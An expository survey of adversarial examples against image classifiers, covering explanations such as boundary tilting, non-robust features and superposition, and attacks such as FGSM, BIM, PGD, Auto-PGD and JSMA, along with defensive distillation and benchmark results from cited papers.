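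Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, constructed a classifier with such pockets of error. It classifies numbers as positive or negative, and it is right for every irrational number and wrong for every rational one. A randomly drawn real number is almost certain to be irrational, so a random test will almost certainly find no errors, even though there are errors arbitrarily close to every test point. Nobody has explained why training would produce a rule like this.

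Tabacof and Valle's noise experiments had already suggested that adversarial examples are not isolated points, but that doesn't make linearity the cause. A gently curved boundary that runs too close to the images would also create broad adversarial regions.

### Linear classifiers that are hard to fool

For a two-class linear classifier, the smallest ε that reaches the boundary is

|w · x + b| / Σ|w_i|

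In the four-input example, this ratio is 1/8. The product ε · m · n concerns only the denominator. Tanay and Griffin object that the numerator grows too. If the distributions of pixel values and weights stay the same, the activation w · x increases in proportion to n, and the ratio doesn't change.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and training a linear support vector machine on each version. The L2 norm of the perturbation needed to fool the classifier on 99% of the digits rose from 4.6 to 31. But the larger images have 51 times as many pixels, so the root mean square change per pixel was about 0.16 in both cases, and the larger images were no easier to attack.

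Enlarging a digit adds pixels but no detail, so the test shows only that higher resolution alone need not make a classifier more vulnerable. Regularization may also help explain why this result differs from that of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who found that the effect of input dimension persists after training but fades under stronger regularization. Tanay and Griffin regularized their classifiers heavily enough to reduce their accuracy somewhat.

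Tanay and Griffin give a more direct counterexample using images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 10,000 inputs. The left half of each image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine learns weights near zero on the left and nearly equal weights on the right, and separates the classes perfectly. To reach its boundary, an attacker has to turn all 5,000 pixels on the right mid-grey, a change of 0.5 each. A person would also place that image halfway between the classes. The classifier has no adversarial examples even though it is linear and has many inputs, so those two properties are not enough to cause them.

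Tanay and Griffin propose that adversarial examples arise from the tilt of the classifier's boundary. Images vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others. A classifier can give a low-variance direction a large weight without changing many of its answers, because the training images barely differ along it. In one of their calculations, the variance is 1 in one direction and a millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9° to 81° changes the labels of only 0.2% of images. But the distance from a typical image to the boundary shrinks with the cosine of the angle, to about a sixth of its original length, so a short step in the low-variance direction now crosses the boundary.

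In their experiments, weaker regularization allowed more tilting. This fits the L-BFGS results on linear MNIST models, where the attack needed larger perturbations under heavier weight decay. A tilted boundary can still be perfectly flat, in which case FGSM finds the best L∞ step. So although boundary tilting is a rival explanation of the vulnerability, it is compatible with the idea that one straight step is often enough.

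### How straight the path is

*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2019) gives an algorithm that divides a line through input space into the exact pieces on which a ReLU network is linear. As an input moves along the line, the signal reaching a ReLU changes at a constant rate until it crosses zero, where the unit switches on or off and the slope of the network's output can change. The algorithm finds these crossings layer by layer.

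If a network were linear between an image and its FGSM version, the line between them would cross only one linear piece, but Sotoudeh and Thakur found many. For normally trained networks on one of their two data sets, the FGSM direction had a median of 1.36 times as many pieces per unit of length as a random direction. The middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76, so about a quarter of the FGSM lines had no more pieces per unit of length than a random direction.

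They acknowledge that this test is stricter than the linear explanation requires, since many pieces could have nearly the same slope. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the path and found an average error of more than 250%. They conclude that the tangent is a poor approximation and that the linear explanation fails.

That conclusion is too strong when the question is whether one step is enough, because a gradient can change greatly while the slope along the attacker's path stays the same. Suppose the gradient for two pixels is (1, 1) at the image and (4, −2) further along the path. The difference between them is three times as long as the original gradient, an error of 300%. But FGSM raises both pixels equally, so for each unit added to both pixels, the loss rises by 1 + 1 = 2 at the start and by 4 − 2 = 2 later.

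A linear step is often good enough over short distances, even though the network is not linear along its path. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that average gradient size tracked vulnerability closely and that the first-order term of the loss appeared to account for most of the damage from small perturbations. On ImageNet, the errors that FGSM adds grow almost in proportion to ε while ε is very small, then level off.

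Sotoudeh and Thakur's comparison of training methods is harder to reconcile with linearity as the cause. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer linear pieces than ordinary ones, so the more robust networks were also more linear. The shift ε · m · n depends on how steep a function is, and a linear function with a shallow slope changes little over a short step.

### Where the sensitive directions come from

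In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) look for the source of that steepness in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive even when an attacker applies the worst allowed perturbation to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards a model for using any predictive feature, including patterns that people can't see.

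To show that such features exist, they slightly perturbed each training image until a standard model assigned it to a chosen target class, then relabelled it as that class. A person would see a data set full of wrong labels, such as dogs marked "cat". A new model trained on these images still classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy. The perturbations must have carried information useful for recognizing real cats.

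In a companion experiment, they rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features a robust model used. Standard training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier. The same training on images rebuilt from a standard model's features gave good accuracy but almost no robustness, so the difference had to come from the data.

This doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues mention that Nakkiran constructed some from which a model learns nothing that generalizes. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that non-robust features are useful, arguing that really useful features should also be enough to learn good general representations.

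Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They started from random noise, climbed the gradient until a CIFAR-10 network was at least 90% confident of a class, and repeated this to map the region for that class. By one measure, the region extended in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while natural images of a class varied in only about 10 to 20. They argue that such a large region passes close to every image. Across 18 networks, those with lower-dimensional regions were more robust.

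Dimension can't be the whole explanation either. In Tanay and Griffin's black-and-white example, the class regions also extend in every dimension, yet each image is far from the other class. The starting noise varies in every dimension too, so the measurement partly reflects how little the climb had to change that noise.

Another recent line of work concerns superposition, in which a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions. The features' directions must overlap, so activating one feature slightly activates others. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, describe an attack that slightly changes many overlapping features, each of which adds a little to the target. These contributions add up much as they do in ε · m · n, with overlaps in place of weights. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, vulnerability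 rose as the networks represented more features, and adversarial training reduced superposition.

Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is indirect and weakest for one-step attacks. They counted active features with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a layer's activity into a few learned components. In the last stage, FGSM raised the average count only from 126 to 128, while a multi-step attack raised it to 351.

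The experiment that best separates linearity from vulnerability is in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025). Its main toy network is linear, with a narrow middle layer. Each input counts as evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the most evidence, so they can check whether a perturbation has changed the right answer. The network stayed linear in both of the cases they compared. When there were more classes than middle units, the classes' representations overlapped, and iterative attacks succeeded, closely matching the direction that the overlaps predict (cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97). When each class had its own dimension, the overlap disappeared, and none of 1,000 attempts succeeded at any perturbation size they tried.

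Stevinson and colleagues say that linearity makes gradient attacks possible and that overlap determines which directions are sensitive. They show that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary. In CIFAR-10 vision transformers, the correlation between class overlap and an attack's effects on other classes was 0.89 when the last layer had two dimensions, but 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class.

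Results from deeper layers conflict. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Gorton and Lewis's findings with those of Bereska and colleagues, who used a different measure and found that the effective number of features can rise as a network becomes more robust.

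## The basic iterative and least-likely class methods

FGSM computes the whole perturbation from a single gradient, which is why a larger perturbation budget adds few errors on ImageNet. In 2016 work on physical images, Kurakin and colleagues divided the perturbation into small steps and computed a new gradient before each one. They called this the basic iterative method (BIM) and added a targeted form, the least-likely class method. BIM with a random starting point was later called projected gradient descent (PGD), which researchers still use to test image classifiers.

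### Step, clip, repeat

BIM starts at the original image X and repeats the same operations. It computes the input gradient at the current image, moves each pixel by a small amount α along the sign of its gradient entry, and clips the result:

X_0 = X

X_{N+1} = Clip(X_N + α · sign(∇J(X_N, y)))

Here y is the true label and X_N is the image after N steps. The clip treats each pixel separately. If a pixel had the value X in the original image and a step would take it to X′, the clip returns

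min(255, X + ε, max(0, X − ε, X′)).

With ε = 8, a pixel that starts at 100 can take values from 92 to 108. A pixel that starts at 250 can only range from 242 to 255, because 255 is the maximum brightness. The limits are calculated from the original image, so a pixel can't move by more than ε, no matter how many steps the method takes.

Kurakin and colleagues set α to 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, so each step changes a pixel by one brightness level. They ran min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, which gives 5 steps for ε = 4, 10 for ε = 8 and 20 for ε = 16. This heuristic allows enough steps for a pixel to reach the edge of the box, plus a few more, while limiting computation, since each step takes one backward pass.

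At ε = 16, a pixel whose gradient entry never changes sign reaches its limit after 16 steps, and clipping keeps it there for the last four. A pixel whose entry is positive on 14 steps and negative on six ends up eight levels brighter. FGSM would have moved both pixels by 16, so BIM's perturbations are usually finer than FGSM's at the same ε.

An example with two inputs shows what the repeated gradients achieve. Let the loss be

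x₁ + x₂ − 10x₂²

and let the attack start at (0, 0) with ε = 0.2. The gradient is (1, 1 − 20x₂), which equals (1, 1) at the start. FGSM raises both inputs by 0.2 and lands on (0.2, 0.2), where the loss is 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.4 = 0. The tangent predicted a rise of 0.4, but the attack has gained nothing. BIM with four steps of 0.05 takes a different route:

| Step | Gradient before the step | Point after the step | Loss |
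|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0.05) | 0.075 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (0.10, 0.05) | 0.125 |
| 3 | (1, 0) | (0.15, 0.05) | 0.175 |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (0.20, 0.05) | 0.225 |

After the first step, the slope for x₂ is zero, so x₂ stays at 0.05 while x₁ continues to the edge of the box. The final loss of 0.225 is the highest in the box. FGSM missed this maximum because it used the slope at x₂ = 0 for the whole step to x₂ = 0.2.

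Some attacks with similar names omit the box. For example, the iterative sign attack that Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) describe in *Foolbox* does not clip to ε. Their library instead tunes the step size to find the smallest perturbation that works, so the attack serves as a substitute for L-BFGS that needs less computation, rather than as a test at a fixed ε.

### Aiming at the least likely class

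Like FGSM, BIM only pushes the image away from the true class. This is adequate for MNIST and CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are clearly different, but on ImageNet it may merely swap one breed of sled dog for another. Kurakin and colleagues therefore also ran the loop towards the class that the network ranks last for the original image:

y_LL = argmin_y p(y | X)

X_{N+1} = Clip(X_N − α · sign(∇J(X_N, y_LL)))

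The step size and the number of steps are the same as for BIM. The attack chooses the target once, before the first step, but recomputes the direction at each step.

Recomputing the gradient at each step is especially useful for reaching a distant target, which a single step rarely does. In the earlier example, classes A, B and C have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If C is the target, the first step favours pixel changes that raise C's logit, with weight 0.91, and lower those of A and B, with weights 0.67 and 0.24. Suppose the probabilities are 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45 a few steps later. The weights are now 0.55 for raising C, 0.45 for lowering A and only 0.10 for lowering B, so the attack concentrates on raising C and lowering A. A one-step attack would have used the first set of weights throughout.

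### Accuracy on 50,000 images

Kurakin and colleagues compared the three methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, using Inception v3 and budgets from 2 to 128. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues published exact top-1 accuracies for budgets up to 16:

| Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| BIM | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
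| Least-likely class | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The network used to test the two iterative methods scored 78.3% on unaltered images. The copy used to test FGSM had trained for less time and scored 76.8%, but this difference is small compared with the gaps in the table.

BIM lowered accuracy by about ten points more than FGSM at every ε, but it became only slightly more effective as ε grew. Under the least-likely class method, the network classified almost no images correctly at ε = 16. This method was weaker than BIM only at ε = 2, where the true class remained among the network's five highest-ranked classes for 49.3% of images, against 43.1% under BIM. BIM directly lowers the true class's score, while the least-likely class method mainly has to raise another class above it. At ε = 4 and above, the least-likely class method was also stronger on this measure.

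The plateau in BIM's results is odd. At ε = 16, the least-likely class method fooled the network on nearly every image, so nearly every image must have an adversarial example inside the box. BIM, with the same budget and 20 steps, failed to find one for about a quarter of the images. Four Inception networks showed a similar gap on 1,000 images, with BIM causing error rates of 73% to 79% and the least-likely class method causing 99% to 100%.

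A vanishing gradient could produce such failures. Croce and Hein (2020) explain in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that when a network gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. The sign of zero is zero, so pixels with a zero gradient don't change. The least-likely class method avoids this because the loss for a very improbable class has a large gradient with respect to the logits. However, standard Inception v3 training uses label smoothing, which discourages probabilities close to 1, so this explanation may not apply here.

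Above ε = 16, the comparison gradually loses its meaning. BIM stopped improving and lost its lead at around ε = 48, but FGSM overtook it only by destroying the content of the images. At ε = 128, where accuracy under FGSM was almost zero, two neighbouring grey pixels with values of 120 and 130 can become 248 and 2, so the image turns into a pattern of gradient signs. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so that no classifier could tell them apart.

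BIM could in principle damage an image as much, since its rule allows 132 steps at ε = 128. But a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient entry has the same sign at nearly every step. If the sign were random at each step, the pixel would typically end up about √132, or 11, levels from where it started. Kurakin and colleagues observed that the iterative methods left images recognizable even at high ε. They limited their further experiments, including those with photographs of printed images, to ε of at most 16. People see perturbations of that size as slight noise, if they notice them at all.

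### PGD and the inner maximization

Mądry and colleagues placed the attack inside a larger problem. They wanted a network whose loss stays low even when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's weights, L is the loss, and S is the set of allowed perturbations, such as the box of size ε. The average is over images x and their labels y. Training does the outer minimization. The inner maximization is the attack, which FGSM solves approximately in one step and BIM in several.

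Goodfellow and colleagues had already derived FGSM from this inner problem by replacing the loss with its linear approximation. Mądry and colleagues instead asked how well an attacker can solve the original, nonlinear problem using gradients. They recognized the multi-step sign attack as a form of projected gradient descent, an established method of constrained optimization. Projection moves a point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. For a box, this is the same as BIM's clipping step. The attack descends the negative loss, which increases the loss.

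(Their printed formula contains a slip. It takes the gradient at the original x at every step, instead of at the current point. Read literally, it would repeat the first step of the two-input example until it reached FGSM's useless answer of (0.2, 0.2).)

PGD changes only the algorithm's starting point, which it picks at random from the box around the image. A second run can therefore follow another path and end at another local maximum, so the attacker can run PGD several times and keep the result with the highest loss. If one start in ten leads to an adversarial example, 20 independent runs find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

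To explore the loss inside the box, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The local maxima it found were about as far apart as randomly chosen points, but their loss values were nearly the same, without extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

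The agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it looks, because 100,000 runs of one algorithm can all miss the same thing. Mądry and colleagues accept that isolated maxima with a much higher loss may exist. Small differences in loss can also decide whether a label changes, as their own tests of a robustly trained MNIST network show (ε = 0.3, pixels from 0 to 1, steps of 0.01):

| Attack | Random starts | Accuracy |
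|---|---|---|
| FGSM | – | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

Twenty short runs found more adversarial examples than one long run, but they also took eight times as many backward passes. On a CIFAR-10 network with a perturbation budget of 8 on the 0-to-255 scale, accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% after 7 PGD steps of size 2, and 45.8% after 20 such steps.

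### Choosing the step size

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for defenses. Its user must choose the number of steps, the step size and the number of starts, and current papers usually set the step size as a fraction of ε. *The Shape of Events* (2026) uses the conventional 2.5ε divided by the number of steps. A pixel can then move 2.5ε in total, enough to cross the 2ε-wide box from any random start. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) takes 20 steps of 0.25ε from each of three starts and keeps the worst result for each image.

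PGD can be weaker than FGSM if its steps are too small. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a classifier that detects malicious network traffic. They averaged its accuracy over a range of budgets up to 0.3, on features scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The average was 0.713 under FGSM and 0.761 under ten-step PGD with a step size of 0.01. Raising the step size to 0.05 lowered the PGD average to 0.679. The small step size explains the result better than the repeated clipping that Rajhans and Khawarev blame, because ten steps of 0.01 move a feature by at most 0.1, so the attack can't reach the edge of the box at larger budgets.

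A step that is too large can instead make the attack cycle around the best point. In the two-input example, steps of 0.04 carry x₁ to the edge but make x₂ alternate between 0.04 and 0.08, on either side of its best value, 0.05. The loss then alternates between 0.224 and 0.216. Because each step depends only on the current point, an attack that returns to an earlier point repeats the same cycle for as long as it runs.

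Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that this happens often at the edge of the box when PGD fails to fool a network. They ran up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 per image, and stopped as soon as the label changed or a point recurred. On one robustly trained ImageNet network, this cut the total number of steps from 29.1 million to 2.7 million without changing the measured accuracy of 58.15%. Successful attacks on that network took a median of three steps, so most of the original steps had gone to images that the attack would never fool. On two of their CIFAR-100 networks, however, cycles were rare and stopping early cut the number of steps by less than 2%.

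Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD adjusts its step size during the attack. It starts with steps of 2ε, which can cross the entire box, and decides at set checkpoints whether to halve them. In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. Auto-PGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has not improved since then and the last checkpoint left the step size unchanged. After halving, it returns to the best point so far. Each move also includes a quarter of the previous one, as a form of momentum.

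In the two-input example, halving the step size twice, from 0.04 to 0.01, would let x₂ move from 0.04 to exactly 0.05. The attack explores the box with large steps early on, then refines the best point with smaller ones. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes the same schedule as part of its evaluation. Auto-PGD also keeps the sign step for L∞ attacks. *Rethinking PGD Attack* (2023) observes that the main successors of PGD all keep it, even though the sign discards the relative sizes of the gradient's entries.

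The evidence on whether the schedule helps is mixed. With the cross-entropy loss, Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD beat the best of six fixed-step versions on 32 of 43 robustly trained networks. But the average gain was small. Accuracy averaged 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that won most often. When Doldo and colleagues compared the attacks on seven CIFAR networks, fixed steps of ε/4 reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five of them, and by 7 to 11 points more on four of those five.

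Gaps that large may have as much to do with the set-up as with the algorithm. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, benchmarked 102 attacks and scored each by how close it came to the best result of any attack on the same network. Auto-PGD was among the strongest, but on CIFAR-10 it scored 90.9% in one software library and 26% in another. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

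### How many steps are enough?

Iterative attacks need few steps to fool an undefended network at the usual budgets. Doldo and colleagues fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 ImageNet classifier in a median of three steps with ε = 4/255 on the 0-to-1 scale. This suggests that the plateau in BIM's early results on Inception v3 is not typical of iterative sign attacks.

Restarting the attack from different random points usually raises its success rate a little. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised the success rate on every data set but did not change which type of model was more vulnerable.

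The number of steps matters much more when the budget is small enough for a network to withstand a short attack. *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used such budgets to test 42 pretrained image networks. The tests mainly used the L2 form of PGD, which follows the gradient itself instead of its sign, with two step sizes and five restarts for each. One vision transformer's accuracy on the images it had originally classified correctly was 60.1% after 10 steps but only 8.4% after 200. Another's fell by just 2 percentage points. Testing all the networks took 41 hours of GPU time with 200 steps and about 2 hours with 10.

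A network's survival rate after 10 steps did not predict how far it would later fall (rank correlation −0.006). A better predictor was how much more 10 steps reduced the true class's lead over its closest rival than one step did, relative to the drop that the tangent predicts. This measure had a rank correlation of 0.811 with the later fall, and 0.819 when Huang and colleagues repeated the test under an L∞ limit.

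## The Jacobian-based saliency map attack

FGSM, BIM and PGD usually change almost every pixel by a small amount. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) aims for a small L0 size, so it changes only a few pixels, but by a large amount. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced this targeted white-box attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*. They expected it to be especially useful against malware detectors, because programs are harder to alter than images.

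### One gradient for each class

FGSM needs only one backward pass because the loss is a single number. JSMA instead uses the derivatives of the output for every class, which form the Jacobian matrix, with one row per class and one column per pixel. For MNIST, the matrix has 10 × 784 = 7,840 entries, each giving the rate at which one class's output changes as one pixel gets brighter.

The loss gradient is a weighted sum of the rows of the logits' Jacobian, with weights that depend on the predicted probabilities. FGSM uses only this sum, while JSMA keeps the rows separate so the attacker can combine them in other ways.

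Papernot and colleagues compute the Jacobian from the first layer to the last and call it the "forward derivative". Backpropagation gives the same matrix, but each backward pass yields only one row, so MNIST's ten classes take ten passes. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers have largely overlooked the computation required, which grows with the number of features and the number of classes.

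Papernot and colleagues showed how uneven the derivatives can be with a toy network trained to round two inputs to 0 or 1 and compute their logical AND. Its output was 0.11 at the point (1, 0.37) but 0.95 at (1, 0.43). Both points round to (1, 0), for which the correct answer is 0, so (1, 0.43) is an adversarial example. The derivative with respect to the second input has a sharp spike near these points and is small wherever either input is close to 0. An attacker can use such differences to decide which inputs to change.

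### Scoring pixels and pairs

To reach a target class t, the attacker wants to raise t's output and lower the others. For each pixel i, let a_i be the derivative of the target's output and b_i the sum of the derivatives of all the other outputs. The saliency map for brightening pixels gives pixel i the score

S_i = a_i · |b_i| if a_i ≥ 0 and b_i ≤ 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise.

A pixel gets a high score if brightening it raises the target's output and lowers the others' total. A second map, for darkening pixels, reverses the signs:

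S_i = |a_i| · b_i if a_i ≤ 0 and b_i ≥ 0, and S_i = 0 otherwise.

Very few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs by adding the derivatives of two pixels before applying the rule. Papernot and colleagues give this example:

| | Target's derivative (a) | Sum for the other classes (b) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pixel | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Second pixel | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| Both together | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |

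The first pixel strongly raises the target's output but fails because it also slightly raises the others. The second fails because it slightly lowers the target's output. Together they raise the target's output and lower the others, so the pair scores 4.5 × 5.9 = 26.55. Larger groups could be more flexible, but the number of combinations grows quickly. An MNIST image already has 306,936 pairs, and Carlini and Wagner could not run the pair search on full-size ImageNet pictures.

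With pairs, the attack on MNIST runs as follows:

1. Compute the Jacobian at the current image.
2. Score every pair of pixels still in the search and choose the pair with the highest score.
3. Add θ to both pixels. With θ = +1 and pixels from 0 to 1, both become fully white.
4. Remove pixels that have reached 0 or 1 from the search.
5. Stop if the network assigns the target class, if the attack has reached its limit on changed pixels, or if no pixels remain. Otherwise, return to step 1.

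The search is greedy and takes the best pair at each step. It never undoes a change, so a pixel that has turned white stays white even if the change later proves unhelpful. The score uses the slope at the pixel's current value, although the pixel may then move across the whole brightness range. Papernot and colleagues chose the large step because smaller values of θ required changing more pixels.

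The outputs in these formulas could be either probabilities or logits. Probabilities add up to 1, so any rise in the target's probability equals the total fall in the others. With probabilities, therefore, b_i = −a_i, the score is a_i², and the best pair consists of the two best single pixels. The derivatives can also be extremely small, because the derivative of a class's probability is proportional to that probability. If the network gives the target a probability of one in a million, every entry in the target's row is multiplied by that factor.

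Papernot and colleagues used the last hidden layer, whose ten outputs are the logits, because they found that the softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the saliency maps less accurate. The two conditions on a and b are needed because logits don't have to add up to a fixed number, so changing one pixel can raise all of them at once.

### Results on MNIST

Papernot and colleagues attacked a version of LeNet, an early convolutional network for reading digits. It classified 99.41% of the MNIST test images correctly. They first took one image of each digit and tried to turn it into each of the other nine, with no limit on how many pixels could change. All 90 attempts succeeded, whether the attack brightened or darkened pixels. The brightening attack changed between 2 and 108 pixels.

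The main experiment used 30,000 images, 10,000 each from the training, validation and test sets. Each image had nine targets, for a total of 270,000 attempts. The attack could change at most 14.5% of an image's pixels, which allowed 56 iterations, or 112 changed pixels. It reached its target in 97.10% of attempts, and successful attempts changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, about 32 out of 784.

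Darkening pixels worked less often under a limit, succeeding in 64.7% of 9,000 attempts, although the successful attempts changed slightly fewer pixels (3.62%). Papernot and colleagues suggest that darkening removes information the network needs to recognize the target. The mostly black background of MNIST images probably contributes too, because it leaves far fewer pixels to darken than to brighten.

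The success rate also depends on how the defender trained the network. In *Probabilistic Jacobian-based Saliency Maps Attacks*, Combey, Loison and colleagues (2020) attacked a LeNet that classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, compared with 98.93% for the original. JSMA succeeded in only 87% of attempts. It succeeded in 96.7% of attempts against a second, less accurate LeNet, which is close to the original result.

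Images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy to change into other digits, while images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard. As targets, 0, 8 and 9 were easy to reach and 1 and 7 were hard. Papernot and colleagues tracked the class probabilities during the attack and found that images in difficult pairs of digits needed more changes to leave their original class. After that, reaching the target took about the same number of changes for all pairs. The researchers link the difference in difficulty to the network's greater confidence in some digits.

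The digits 1 and 7 are especially hard targets, likely in part because the attack could only add white pixels. Both digits consist of a few thin strokes, so turning a 0 into a 1 would normally mean removing white pixels. Confidence in the original digit doesn't explain why these targets are so hard.

To compare pairs of digits, Papernot and colleagues defined a "hardness" measure, which averages the number of changed pixels over a range of success rates. Computing it requires thousands of attacks. They also proposed a quick estimate, the adversarial distance, which is 1 minus the share of pixels with a positive score on the first step. If 78 of an image's 784 pixels have positive scores, its distance to the target is about 0.90. In practice they counted pairs of pixels instead of single pixels, and the average distances broadly matched the hardness of the digit pairs.

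Papernot et al. also ran the attack on an all-black image, and the results for targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 looked like those digits. This suggests that the saliency maps highlight some of the strokes people use to recognize digits. But when Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with stronger attacks, none of the ten results was recognizable. The network could assign the label without those shapes, so the earlier images partly reflect unnecessary changes.

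### Can people still read the digits?

JSMA changes few pixels, but it sets each one to full intensity. Turning a black pixel white is the largest possible L∞ change, 1 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 32 such pixels scattered over a small image are easy to see. The published examples show digits covered in white speckles.

Papernot and colleagues tested how well people could read such images by asking 349 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online platform for paid tasks, whether each image showed a digit and, if so, which one. Participants recognized 97.4% of the unaltered images as digits and named 95.3% correctly. When the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, they recognized 95% as digits and named 90% correctly. Above that threshold, they named 71% correctly.

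A share of 14.29% is 112 pixels, the limit in the main experiment, so most successful attacks stayed well within the range where people could usually read the digit. However, participants misread about one in ten of the altered digits, compared with one in twenty of the originals.

Papernot and colleagues also varied θ, the change made to each pixel. With θ between −0.7 and +0.7, people identified the digits about as well as in the original images, but at −1 and +1 they identified about 90% correctly. An attacker who wants the digit to stay readable may therefore do better by making smaller changes to more pixels.

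Papernot and colleagues concluded that people could not perceive the perturbation, but their study did not test this. They asked participants which digit an image showed, and a person can identify a digit correctly while noticing the altered pixels. The changes are also easy to measure, since in every case the researchers examined, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels was larger in the adversarial image than in the original. Even Carlini and Wagner's later L0 attack, which changes fewer pixels, leaves visible marks on MNIST digits.

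### Defensive distillation

JSMA soon became the main test of a proposed defense. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) adapted distillation, a technique for training a small network to imitate a larger one. Their version keeps the two networks the same size and aims to make the second less sensitive to small changes in its input.

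The method adds a constant T, called the temperature, to the softmax:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A high temperature evens out the probabilities. In the earlier example, the logits of 2, 1 and 0 for classes A, B and C give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 at T = 20. The defender then takes four steps:

1. Train a first network at a high temperature.
2. Use it to assign probabilities for all classes to each training image.
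3. Train a second network on these probabilities instead of the original labels, at the same temperature.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

The probabilities carry more information than a single label. For a badly written 7, the first network might assign 0.6 to 7 and 0.4 to 1. Papernot and colleagues hoped that learning from such labels would keep the second network from becoming too confident and make its outputs change more smoothly around the training images.

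They tested the defense with 900 JSMA attempts per network, allowing up to 112 changed features. These are some of the success rates they measured:

| Temperature | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 10 | 6.78% | 47.56% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on unaltered images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. At T = 100, the average size of the gradients was below 10⁻⁴⁰ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images for the undistilled network. Papernot and colleagues took the smaller gradients as evidence that distillation had made the network less sensitive. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that distillation also stopped FGSM.

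Tiny gradients don't prove that a network is robust. Papernot and colleagues had shown mathematically that raising T shrinks the derivatives of the probabilities if the logits stay fixed, but training changes the logits. A network trained at T = 100 has its logits divided by 100 before the softmax, so it can produce confident answers only if its logits are about 100 times larger. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) found that the average total size of the logits rose from 5.8 in an ordinary network to 482 in a distilled one.

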